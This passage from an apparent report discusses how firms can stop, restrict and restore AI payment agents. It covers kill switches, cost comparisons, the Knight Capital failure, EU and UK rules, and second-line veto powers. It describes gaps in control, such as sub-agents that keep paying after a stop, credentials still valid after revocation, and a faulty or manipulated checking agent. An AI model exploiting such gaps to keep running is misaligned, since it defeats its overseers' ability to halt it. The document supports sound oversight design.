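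The companies involved have applied SAFR to payments, treasury work and other tasks, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). This shows that the design is usable, but it doesn't show how many bad payments it stops.

### Stopping without causing a second problem

If an engineer kills the agent after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent records it, the restarted agent finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. At 240 payments an hour, with three seconds between each instruction and its record, roughly one stop in five will fall in that gap. The usual protection is to build a unique reference from the invoice number and have the payment tool reject any second instruction that carries it. The tool can also hold new payments just before it sends them and let the agent finish recording the ones already sent.

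Revoking the agent's credentials stops new instructions, but the bank will still make payments it has already accepted and scheduled. Someone has to list these payments and ask the bank to cancel the suspect ones, using credentials other than the agent's.

Operators can easily overlook sub-agents when they suspend an agent. If the invoice agent hands foreign-currency payments to a sub-agent with its own key, that sub-agent may keep paying after its parent has stopped. Operators therefore need a current list of every key issued for the agent's work and a command that revokes them all at once.

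A suspension also creates a backlog. In four hours, about 950 invoices worth £855,000 would join the queue. When the agent returns, it may try to pay them all within minutes, because the arrival of invoices normally sets its pace. If the fault is still there, the agent could do more damage in those ten minutes than it would have done in an hour of normal running. The operators should remove any invoices that clerks paid in the meantime, then release the rest gradually.

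The eight or nine clerks the agent replaced now have other jobs, so the company can't simply hand the work back to them. It can still cope for a few hours if it knows which invoices are urgent. If one in ten is due that day, only 24 an hour are urgent, and one clerk can pay those in 48 minutes at two minutes each. If the company can't sort the queue by due date, it will have to treat all 240 an hour as urgent.

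Drills can reveal unplanned delays in stopping an agent. Suppose the assurance team orders a practice stop at 10:00, but the bank's ledger shows the last payment at 10:11 because the agent's key stayed valid for ten minutes after it was revoked. In that time the agent made 44 payments, worth about £39,000. Cutting the life of each key to one minute would reduce the number of payments to a handful. The team should hold some drills on a Saturday night, when the only engineer with the right access may be asleep, and each drill should include returning the agent to service.

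### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One well-documented failure to stop an automated system occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had updated the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since altered that function, so it no longer registered when an order was complete. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for 212 customer requests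 that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the disabled function, so the firm had the information it needed. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Boksic quotes a similar complaint from the SAFR paper, that agents today often escalate problems to people through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag".

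When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not show the limit, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy, and nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight had no procedures for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the cause while the faulty server kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven good servers, which spread the fault to them.

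Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If it grew evenly, it passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, before anyone could have reacted. An automatic block tied to that limit would have cost the firm very little. Knight already had a similar control that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it had not added one to the software that handled its customers' orders.

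The case is weaker evidence against human decisions in general. Knight's staff had no clear instruction to stop first and investigate afterwards, and someone with that instruction and a switch to halt trading could have ended it within a minute or two. Even so, the loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a manager who took ten minutes to be sure would have cost the firm around $100 million.

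### Which events should stop an agent automatically

Connecting every alert to a stop would be a mistake. With the evaluator that produces 835 alerts a month, of which one in 23 is real, the invoice agent would stop about 40 times every working day. Staff would soon find a way to disable the connection.

Totals and simple comparisons make better triggers. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its software with those that entered it. The invoice company can similarly block any payment that would bring the total paid on an invoice above the amount billed. A correct payment should never trip that rule, so a false alarm would usually come from a mistake in the invoice record.

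The period a limit covers also matters. The agent normally pays about £1.7 million a day and has a daily limit of £2 million. If a fault doubled its payment rate from the start of the day, the agent would reach that limit after about four hours and 40 minutes. An hourly limit of £300,000 would stop it after about 42 minutes. But payments bunch at month-end, so the company would have to set a higher hourly limit for those days or expect a false stop.

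An automatic trigger should also take the mildest step that contains the harm, and leave anything more severe to a person. When the agent reaches its hourly limit, the trigger can require approval before payment, so a false alarm delays suppliers only a little. If any alarm suspended the agent completely, an outsider could halt the company's payments by sending it fifty strange invoices. Automatic full suspension makes sense where harm is both fast and irreversible, as at Knight, or where nobody will be available to decide.

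### Who can reach the switch

European law on algorithmic trading requires a stop function and gives independent staff a route to it. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must be able, in an emergency, to withdraw any or all of its open orders immediately from any trading venue it is connected to, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". A recital explains that the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could not withdraw some orders and leave the rest.

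At Knight, the function would have prevented further trades but left the firm holding whatever the server had already bought, just as revoking the invoice agent's credentials does not reverse payments already made.

Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation requires compliance staff, who belong to the second line, to have at all times either contact with the people who can use the kill function or direct access to it themselves. With contact only, a compliance officer who sees a problem at 2 a.m. has to wake a trader and persuade them to act. With direct access, the officer can act alone, but may be less able than a trader to foresee how suddenly cancelling orders will affect the firm's other positions. To reduce that risk, the regulation requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

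Having access to a switch doesn't give staff the authority to use it. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for algorithmic trading when it causes disorderly markets or raises suspicions of market abuse. The article doesn't give them the power to stop trading over a trader's objection, and it doesn't cover an algorithm that is only losing the firm's own money. An invoice company that copied this arrangement would still have to write down when its assurance team may use the switch.

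Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A button that stops an agent but leaves payments half-recorded would not meet this requirement.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It provides for no intermediate steps. A bank that suspects that its lending agent treats one group of applicants unfairly might require a person to approve every refusal. This narrows the agent's autonomy, but the bank is arguably still using the agent, so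 it may not have complied. "Reason to consider" is also a lower threshold than proof. The article lets the bank decide which of its staff makes that judgement. The second line is a sensible choice, because operators would have to report their own system.

Futurium's *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that oversight of an agent has to work on each action, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. That supports checkpoints like SAFR's, but requiring a person to review every action would bring back the workload that agents are supposed to remove. In its framework for agents, IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, instead asks organisations to define significant checkpoints, and warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Neither stop duty applies to the invoice agent,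 which is not a high-risk system under the Act, so the company has to choose its own rules.

### Carrying on, suspending or approving each payment

The team can compare three options for the four hours of Tuesday's inquiry. Suspension costs £6,000 an hour in late-payment charges, lost discounts and clerks' time. Approval before payment costs £1,500 an hour and stops 80% of the harm. This approval needs about eight people, at two minutes a payment.

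| Option | Expected loss from the fault | Cost of the restriction | Expected total | Total if the fault is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20% × £50,000 × 4 = £40,000 | None | £40,000 | £200,000 |
| Suspend | None | £6,000 × 4 = £24,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| Approval before payment | 20% of £40,000 = £8,000 | £1,500 × 4 = £6,000 | £14,000 | £46,000 |

Approval has the lowest expected cost. Suspension costs least if the fault is real, and a company that couldn't absorb a £46,000 loss might reasonably accept a £10,000 higher expected cost to avoid that risk.

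The ranking of the options depends on p, the chance of a fault. Each hour, carrying on costs £50,000p, suspension costs £6,000, and approval costs £10,000p + £1,500. Carrying on and approval cost the same when £40,000p = £1,500, or p = 3.75%. Approval and suspension cost the same when £10,000p = £4,500, or p = 45%. The table repeats this calculation for the other figures, changing one at a time.

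| Figure that changes | Carrying on is cheapest | Approval is cheapest | Suspension is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (20%) | Below 3.75% | 3.75% to 45% | Above 45% |
| Loss from a fault (£50,000 an hour) | Below £9,375 | £9,375 to £112,500 | Above £112,500 |
| Share of harm that approval stops (80%) | Never | Above 55% | Below 55% |
| Cost of suspension (£6,000 an hour) | Never | Above £3,500 | Below £3,500 |

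The team's 20% estimate could be badly wrong without changing the answer, because requiring approval has the lowest expected loss over a wide range of probabilities. A single alert from an evaluator that is right one time in 23 would put the chance of a fault on this scale at about 4%, even if every correct alert meant one. That is barely enough to justify requiring approval and far too low to justify suspension.

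The 80% catch rate is less reliable. Eight people approving a stream of mostly correct payments will start to approve them without checking, and if they catch less than 55% of the harm, suspension is the better choice. The team can test this by planting wrong payments in the approvers' queue. If the approvers catch 16 out of 20, the measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%, which only just rules out the range where suspension is better.

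The length of the inquiry doesn't affect the ranking of the options as long as every cost rises in proportion to time, but a delay in setting up approval does. Suppose it takes an hour to find eight approvers. If the agent carries on during that hour, it costs £10,000, and the next three hours under approval cost £3,500 each, for a total of £20,500. If the company suspends the agent for the first hour and then switches to approval, the total is £16,500. A short suspension followed by approval is therefore often the practical choice, although frequent stops and starts risk half-finished payments and a backlog.

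While managers discuss whether there is a problem, the agent keeps running at an expected cost of £10,000 an hour, compared with £3,500 under approval. The company can avoid most of that cost by agreeing in advance that the assurance team may impose approval on its own judgement before managers meet.

The decision can also change as evidence comes in. If the team finds at noon that two of the unexplained accounts belong to the same stranger, it might raise its estimate of the chance of a fault to 60%. Approval would then cost £7,500 an hour, so the team should suspend the agent. When the chance is 20%, four out of five inquiries will find no fault. Narrowing the agent was still the cheaper choice on what the team knew at 10:00, though operators will be tempted to count these inquiries as the team's mistakes.

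### The right to stop and the right to restore

These figures support giving more people the power to restrict an agent than to restore it. Four hours of unnecessary approval costs £6,000, and the company can end it at any time. Restoring a faulty agent costs £50,000 an hour until someone notices, and the company may not recover the money. The company could let the duty engineer or the duty reviewer act alone to impose approval, or to suspend the agent if they record a reason. Restoration should need agreement from both teams, with the operators explaining the cause and the assurance team checking the evidence. Whether the chief financial officer may overrule the assurance team and reverse a stop is a harder question about accountability.

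The software has to enforce the division of authority between the assurance team and the operators. The team's stop will not last if the operators can re-enable the agent on their own, or if a scheduled job restarts it at 6:00 every morning. The team should therefore have its own block on the agent's credentials, which only an agreed release can remove.

The trading regulation similarly separates stopping from restarting. A firm can cancel its orders immediately, but a person designated by senior management has to authorise any new algorithm or substantial update before it goes live. A repair may well count as a substantial update. The European Commission also expects firms to introduce algorithms with cautious limits on the number, price and value of orders, and to monitor them more intensively at first. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly paused a model built for long tasks and later restored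 it under monitoring.

A cautious return for the invoice agent would start with finding the cause of its errors. Suppose the operators find that the agent had been reading account numbers from the footers of scanned invoices instead of from the supplier file. They correct this, and the assurance team tests the agent on the invoices it got wrong and on new ones designed to provoke the same error. The operators reconcile the queue with the payments that clerks made during the stop. The agent then returns with approval required before every payment, so that any remaining fault causes delays instead of financial losses.

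The rarer the fault, the longer this stage should last. If a fault misdirects nearly a quarter of payments, the chance of seeing 30 correct payments in a row is less than one in a thousand, and 30 payments take under eight minutes at full volume. If a fault affects one payment in 100, the team needs about 300 clean payments, which take well over an hour, before it can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. These counts apply only if the trial includes the kinds of invoice that trigger the fault. If the trouble came from scanned documents, the team has to include enough scans, because clean payments on electronic invoices would not show whether the fault remains.

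The company should set a deadline for reviewing each restriction, such as the end of the same working day, and name a person who must then either extend the restriction or start restoring the agent's autonomy. Unlike an exception, a restriction should not lapse automatically at the deadline, because the agent would regain its powers when nobody was paying attention. But a restriction that nobody reviews can last for months after the fault has gone, while eight people go on approving payments and will pay less attention each week.

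## Who has the last word: the second line and the accountable risk owner

At 10:00 on Tuesday the assurance team requires a person to approve every payment the invoice agent makes. By 10:20 the chief financial officer wants the restriction lifted because it is the last working day of the month, suppliers are phoning, and he will have to explain any late payments to the board. He asks why a team that doesn't own the risk should be able to overrule the person who does.

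### The argument against a veto

The case for limiting the team to advice is that the chief financial officer can't fairly answer for something he doesn't control. On this view, a team that can stop the agent takes control away from him, so he no longer really answers for it. Since the team never accepted the risk, nobody answers for the agent.

Both steps sound right only because "control" changes meaning between them. The first is plausible if control means some ability to affect the outcome, but the second is plausible only if it means having the sole say.

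The chief financial officer is accountable for the agent even though he doesn't have sole or complete control over it. More than 36,400 payments a month were meant to go out without anyone's approval, and he can't predict what the agent will do with the next one. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some managers in UK finance argued that it was unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand, while the FCA thought it reasonable to expect a degree of understanding. Mondaq adds that the FCA expects senior managers to know enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their own area, but not to master every technical detail.

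The weaker reading of the first step is harder to dismiss. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a national food chain's president under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act over food contaminated by rodents in one of its warehouses. He had delegated sanitation, but he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. The Court accepted that an executive could raise as a defense that he had been powerless to do so. The Act also covers medicines, and a US drug company must have an internal quality unit that can reject any batch. The company's executives can still be liable, which is some evidence that they can remain accountable when someone else holds a veto.

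The second step exaggerates what a veto takes away. The chief financial officer loses only the power to run the agent while the team objects. He still decides whether to have an agent, who builds it, what it costs and how clerks would cope without it, and he can switch it off at any time. Nobody can make him run an agent he thinks is dangerous, so he keeps control over the harm it does by running. But he loses control over the harm from stopping it, such as a late payment on a day when the team is wrong, so it would be unfair to hold him entirely responsible for that harm.

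The remaining worry is that an owner will check less carefully if he knows someone will check after him. Suppose the operators propose 100 changes to the agent in a year, of which 10 would cause losses. If the chief financial officer decides alone and misses 20% of the bad changes, two get through. If a team with a veto then misses 30% of the bad changes he approves, and its misses are unrelated to his, the expected number falls to 0.6. But if he relies on the team to catch mistakes and starts to miss 60%, the number rises to 1.8, which removes most of the benefit. If he missed more than about 67%, the company would be better off without the veto.

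A company can measure how much a risk owner relaxes his own scrutiny because the second-line team also reviews changes. It can have the chief financial officer record his decision and reasons before he sees the team's verdict. Then, among the changes the team rejected, it can track the share he had approved. If that share rises over a year while the changes stay much the same, he is probably relying on the team.

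### How three lines blurred responsibility

British banks had this problem long before AI agents. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after banks had manipulated the LIBOR interest rate. The Commission's June 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, concluded that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred and accountability diluted. Risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the front line, and much of the work had turned into box-ticking. The Commission also complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

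The same thing could happen with an agent. After a loss of £400,000, the operators point to a clean report from the assurance team. The team replies that it relied on the operators' figures for how many traces they had kept. The chief financial officer says he acted on two favourable reports. All three statements may be true, but the board still doesn't know whose decision it was to keep the agent running.

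Defenders of the three lines replied that banks had applied them badly. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, writing in 2015 for the Financial Stability Institute, a training body for bank supervisors, traced the failures to poor incentives in the first line and a second line without enough independence or skill. They proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. That could help if the auditors and supervisors share what they know, but it also gives everyone another report to rely on.

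The Commission's complaint about status supports giving the second line more power, as long as this doesn't add to the blurring it also criticized. Parliament responded by making named people answerable for decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. At a large bank the chief risk officer is one of these managers and answers for the risk function, just as the finance chief answers for the finance department. A non-executive director is personally responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence.

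The regulators can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. The regulators must prove all three. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped that requirement in 2016 before it was ever applied. The FCA's guidance also rules out judging managers with hindsight.

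An outsourcing case shows how the test applies when control is imperfect. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many had trouble using their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks alongside the FCA, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He didn't control the supplier's engineers, but the regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

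If the invoice company were a bank, its chief financial officer could accept a decision to stop the agent and still be accountable under the test. Planning for days when the agent is down would be one of his reasonable steps. He could also lawfully overrule a warning, but he would need to explain what he knew that the team didn't.

### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The regime contains little guidance on how much checking of an AI system is enough. According to the software vendor Aveni, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA in January 2026 to provide guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. An FCA director had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI.

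On 19 October the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes them as 20 short, illustrative case studies that create no new requirements. Managers can therefore learn what other firms did, but not how much assurance would protect them.

The poor examples are more useful for this dispute. The National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI tools before they had clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. The invoice company is in the same position as these firms if it first discusses the team's powers at 10:20 on the last working day of the month.

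In the good examples Mondaq describes, senior managers own the risks of AI in their business areas from the design stage. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel could object to the idea of an invoice agent, but it would not learn that the agent splits invoices unless it also read the agent's traces. The article also reports that some firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

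Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) also warns that manual review can create a false sense of comfort and can become a box-ticking exercise. Both warnings apply to the chief financial officer if he signs whatever the team sends him.

According to Mondaq's summary, the FCA expects firms to give control functions, such as compliance, risk and internal audit, the expertise to challenge AI and "appropriate authority to intervene where appropriate". This goes further than the auditors' model, which lists monitoring and challenge for the second line. But the FCA leaves each firm to decide what is appropriate, so a firm could meet the FCA's expectation with a veto or a weaker power.

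The FCA also wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. A restriction that catches a misdirected payment run might count as a near miss, in which case the regulator would see some of the disputes that the team won. It would be less likely to hear about disputes in which the owner overruled the team and no incident followed.

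### Four ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | What the team can do | Best case | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Object in writing | One person clearly decides, quickly and with good information | The owner ignores a correct warning |
| Veto | Block the agent until the team is satisfied | A dangerous agent never goes live | The team blocks useful work, or approves everything to avoid a fight |
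| Temporary restriction | Limit the agent until a deadline, when the limit lapses or a higher body decides | The harm stops while someone senior weighs both cases | The higher body delays, or always backs the same side |
| Separate authority | Own the standard and every exception to it | Operators know the rule in advance and can't rewrite it | The standard goes out of date, or ignores what it costs |

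In EU banks, the head of risk has an advisory role by default. Under the 2021 internal governance guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, the head of risk must be able to challenge decisions by managers and the board, and the bank should document the grounds for any objection. The business and ultimately the board remain accountable for the decision. A bank may also give the head of risk a veto over decisions below board level, such as a loan or a limit, but it should then specify the veto's scope, the appeal process and the board's role.

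Under these provisions, European supervisors expected some banks to have both a veto and an accountable business, which weakens the claim that the two can't coexist. But the veto is optional and subject to appeal, and it never binds the board. The guidelines are not legally binding, though banks should make every effort to comply. Revised guidelines will replace the 2021 text two months after publication in all EU languages, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026). The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) kept a separate section on the head of risk.

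The final text also requires banks to keep a map of senior people's duties, including how they reach decisions, and to use it to find gaps. The power to stop agents belongs on that map. If the map says that both the finance chief and the head of risk "oversee" the invoice agent, that is a gap, because it doesn't show which of them decides whether to stop it.

US medicines law requires drug makers to give their quality unit a veto. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers and finished medicines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) also lets it review production records to check that no errors have occurred, or that someone has fully investigated any that did. These records are roughly equivalent to an agent's traces.

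A legal veto still depends on people using it. FDAnews reproduces findings about a company whose written procedures left out the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, and reviewed and approved its manufacturing and quality control records.

The veto suits medicines because a finished batch can wait in a warehouse while the quality unit compares it with a written specification. A new version of the invoice agent can also wait, since the old version keeps paying suppliers. But the running agent makes about 240 payments an hour, so it can't wait. A veto therefore works better for controlling releases than for controlling live work.

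For live work, a *temporary restriction* lets the team act within minutes and gives the chief financial officer a quick appeal. If the restriction lapses when the deadline passes without a decision, he can end it by stalling, but if it continues, the team can prolong it by stalling. The company could instead replace a suspension at the deadline with a requirement for approval before payment, which would stay in force until someone decides. On Tuesday's figures, a deadline of one eight-hour working day limits the cost of an unnecessary suspension to £48,000, and approval costs £12,000 a day after that.

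The chief executive, with a named deputy, could decide within the day, whereas a board committee that meets quarterly would be too slow. The decision must not rest with the chief financial officer, which would turn the restriction into advice, or with the chief risk officer, which would turn it into a veto. If the possible harm is irreversible, the chief risk officer should be able to appeal to the chair of the board's risk committee, because a chief executive under pressure to hit a profit target may favour finance. Whoever overrules the second-line team should sign the decision and give reasons, and is then accountable for it.

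A *separate authority* owns the rule. NASA adopted a version of this after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Medicines law also includes it. According to LabCE's *Quality Control Unit*, the unit approves or rejects every procedure or specification that affects a medicine's identity, strength, quality or purity. For the invoice company, the team could own the rule that nobody pays into a recently changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier.

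This arrangement answers the objection about control better than the others. The chief financial officer knows the rule before he launches the agent, budgets for it, and chooses how to meet it. But the authority may keep adding rules, because each one looks worthwhile when it answers for fraud and not for costs such as late payments. The company can limit this by keeping the list short and publishing what each rule costs. The chief financial officer could also ask the risk committee to review any rule once a year.

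The best choice depends on the decision, so the invoice company doesn't need to pick one arrangement for everything.

| Decision | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|
| Whether to use an agent for a job, and what to spend on it | The chief financial officer, after hearing the team's advice |
| Whether a new version or tool may go live in a high-impact agent | The team, against a published standard and subject to appeal |
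| Whether to restrict the agent while it is running | The team until the deadline, then the chief executive |
| What the few rules against irreversible harm require | The team, with a yearly review by the board's risk committee |

No study has compared these arrangements for AI agents, and the medicines and banking regimes developed around slower work. A company whose agents do nothing irreversible might reasonably have a second line that only advises.

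### When the owner overrules a correct warning

Suppose the team warns on 3 November that the agent acts on emailed changes to bank details. The chief financial officer replies that the clerk's phone calls cover the risk and that the fix can wait until January. On 24 November a fraudster takes £400,000.

If the second line can only advise, the company loses the money but has a clear record. The board can ask whether a competent finance chief, knowing what he knew on 3 November, would have relied on the phone calls. His decision was defensible if he had checked the phone log and found every call. If he never looked, he would struggle to explain the team's December finding that 46 payments went out without a call beforehand. The company should therefore require him to answer a warning in writing within a day or two and state the evidence he relied on.

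A temporary restriction would have brought the disagreement to the chief executive by 4 November. She might have sided with him, and the loss would still have happened, but only after two people had made the wrong decision. If the team had owned the standard, he could not have waived the rule.

It would be a mistake to judge the risk owner only on the warning that proved right. Suppose the team issues 20 warnings a year, acting on each one costs £20,000, and ignoring a correct one costs £400,000. If four are correct, acting on all 20 costs £400,000 and avoids £1.6 million in losses. The 16 false alarms might lead him to discount the team's warnings, although acting on every warning saves money as long as more than one in 20 is correct. With a yearly count of warnings, costs and outcomes, he could see this, and the team could see whether its record had fallen below that level.

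### When the team is wrong and customers suffer

Late payments to suppliers are usually recoverable, but suspending some agents can hurt people. Suppose a travel insurer's agent guarantees payment to foreign hospitals so that they will treat the insurer's customers. At 18:00 on a Friday, the insurer's assurance team suspends the agent because the agent seems to be accepting forged hospital bills. The suspicion is wrong, but nobody restores the agent until 9:00 on Monday. Sixty customers need a guarantee during those 63 hours.

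The second-line team answers for stopping the agent. The board should judge that decision on the evidence available on Friday and on whether a milder step would have worked. Letting the agent continue with hospitals it had dealt with before might have covered 50 of the 60 customers. The head of claims, who owns the risk, answers for having nobody to issue guarantees by hand. He can't blame the team for all of the harm, because a failure at the company that supplies the model would have left customers in the same position. The FCA expects firms to have fallback arrangements for AI regardless of what their second line does. Whoever was supposed to hear appeals over the weekend answers for the hours after the deadline.

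This case is the best argument against giving the second line a veto that can't be appealed. It also shows that an overruled owner needs to be able to appeal outside office hours, such as at 19:00 on a Friday.

### When a vendor runs the agent

If a vendor hosts and maintains the invoice agent, the vendor's engineers become the operators, but the chief financial officer remains the risk owner. Similarly, the US medicines rule requires a company's quality unit to approve or reject drugs that another company makes for it under contract. The National Law Review reports that some UK firms relied on vendors' assurances without testing them, although they stay accountable for what they outsource.

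The team usually can't narrow the agent's powers on the vendor's servers. It can block the agent's keys to the company's own bank account and supplier file, but that stops everything at once. For milder steps, such as lowering a limit or holding a payment for approval, the company has to route payments through software it controls. The contract should also include access to traces, permission to submit test invoices and a duty on the vendor to stop the agent when the team asks. Mondaq notes that the FCA recommends considering stronger contractual rights to be told about model changes.

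EU financial firms have to work out which rules apply to such a contract. According to Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management*, the Digital Operational Resilience Act covers services based on information and communication technology, and new EBA guidelines cover the rest. A rented agent would normally come under the Act. If the vendor takes over all supplier payments and uses an agent to make them, it is less clear which rules apply. The risk is the same in both cases, so the firm should ask for the same right to stop the agent.

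### When three departments share an agent

Suppose finance, procurement and human resources all use one agent, to pay invoices, raise orders and settle expenses. The team suspects a fault in the part they share. If the agent keeps running, finance can expect to lose £10,000 an hour, and the other two departments nothing. Suspending it would cost finance £3,000 an hour, procurement £2,500 and human resources £1,500, a total of £7,000. The company as a whole should therefore suspend the agent. But procurement and human resources would lose by it, so if the three department heads vote in their own departments' interests, the agent will keep running.

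The decision therefore needs someone who answers for all three sets of costs. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the UK regulators saw no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI, and that in practice the focus is likely to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. An earlier summary of industry discussions, *AI governance for financial services firms* (2021), left open whether one senior manager or several should lead on AI, depending on a firm's experience and its managers' skills. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents thought existing governance structures and the Senior Managers regime were sufficient for AI risks. They may have been right about an agent used in one department, but when departments share an agent, each manager can be accountable for a department without anyone being accountable for the common part.

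The invoice company could make each department head the risk owner for their department's use, and the chief operating officer the owner of the shared part. The operators should also give each department's work its own keys. Then, if a fault affects only invoices, the team can stop the payments and leave expenses running.

### When the second line uses agents too

With 40,000 traces a month, the assurance team will probably want an agent that investigates alerts and imposes approval requirements by itself at night. That agent could hold up £1.7 million of payments a day, which makes it high-impact under the company's rules. The chief risk officer becomes its risk owner and the assurance team its operators, so they are the first line for this system. They need someone else to challenge them, and they should be at least as open to that challenge as the chief financial officer was on Tuesday.

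Internal audit can examine the checking agent but shouldn't approve its releases or restrict it, because it would then be judging its own decisions. Another risk team could make those decisions if the company has one, and otherwise an outside firm could. The company should also let the agent require approval but not suspend anything or lift a restriction. A cap of, say, two restrictions a night would prevent a faulty or manipulated agent from halting every department. The agent's alerts should go to someone who is on call.

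The FCA will face similar questions about its own agents. The Paypers reports that it is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets. If such an agent wrongly starts an investigation, the FCA will have to explain who was responsible, as it expects firms to do.

### Who pays for a stop

The chief risk officer should answer for the quality of the team's decisions, but the cost of suspending an agent should not come out of her budget. Suspending the invoice agent for four hours costs £24,000, the same as a year of the AI model that grades its traces, so after one false alarm the team would have to choose between stopping agents and examining them. Charging finance would create the opposite problem, because the team could then stop the agent at no cost to itself.

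A central contingency fund avoids both. Ten inquiries a year like Tuesday's, each with four hours of approval, would cost the company £60,000 and reduce its expected losses by £320,000, based on the earlier estimates of the chance of a fault and the harm that approval prevents. The board should see the cost of the stops alongside the estimated savings. It should also see how many stops the team could have avoided with evidence it already had, since only those were mistakes.

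Some costs should stay with finance. If suppliers charge more because nobody had listed which invoices were due that day, the chief financial officer prepared badly, and the fund shouldn't cover the extra cost because that would hide the problem from him.

### Why the team shouldn't repair the agent

The quickest way to end the dispute on Tuesday night may be for a reviewer, who by now understands the fault better than anyone, to correct the agent's instructions herself. But her team would then be reviewing its own work, and the tests she wrote for the correction would miss anything she had misunderstood when she made it.

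If the team also made the repair, the argument against a veto would become correct. When the team only says no, the chief financial officer and his operators still control what the agent does. Once the team writes the agent's instructions, it controls part of the agent's behaviour, and if those instructions cause the next fault, he can fairly say that the design wasn't his.

Medicines law separates these roles. When a batch fails, production staff may be able to reprocess it, but only after the quality unit has reviewed and approved the method. The invoice company can separate them the same way. The team states what the repaired agent must do, such as taking account numbers only from the supplier file, and supplies the invoices that went wrong. The operators decide how to achieve this. If an attempt fails, the team can explain specifically how it failed without dictating the next attempt.

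Some nights the reviewer will be the only available person who can make the change. If waiting and suspending the agent would both do real harm, she should make it. The company should then treat the correction as an emergency change and keep requiring approval for every payment. Before the agent makes any payment without approval, someone who took no part in the correction should test it.

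## Independent review inside frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also run many agents themselves. These agents write code, do research and take tests, often long before the public can use the underlying model. The roughly 1,200 agents that METR investigated after the July attack on Hugging Face were of this kind. A developer needs a second line at least as much as a company that uses agents to pay invoices, but will find one harder to staff because few people understand a new model except the team that built it.

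### Where Schuett drew the lines

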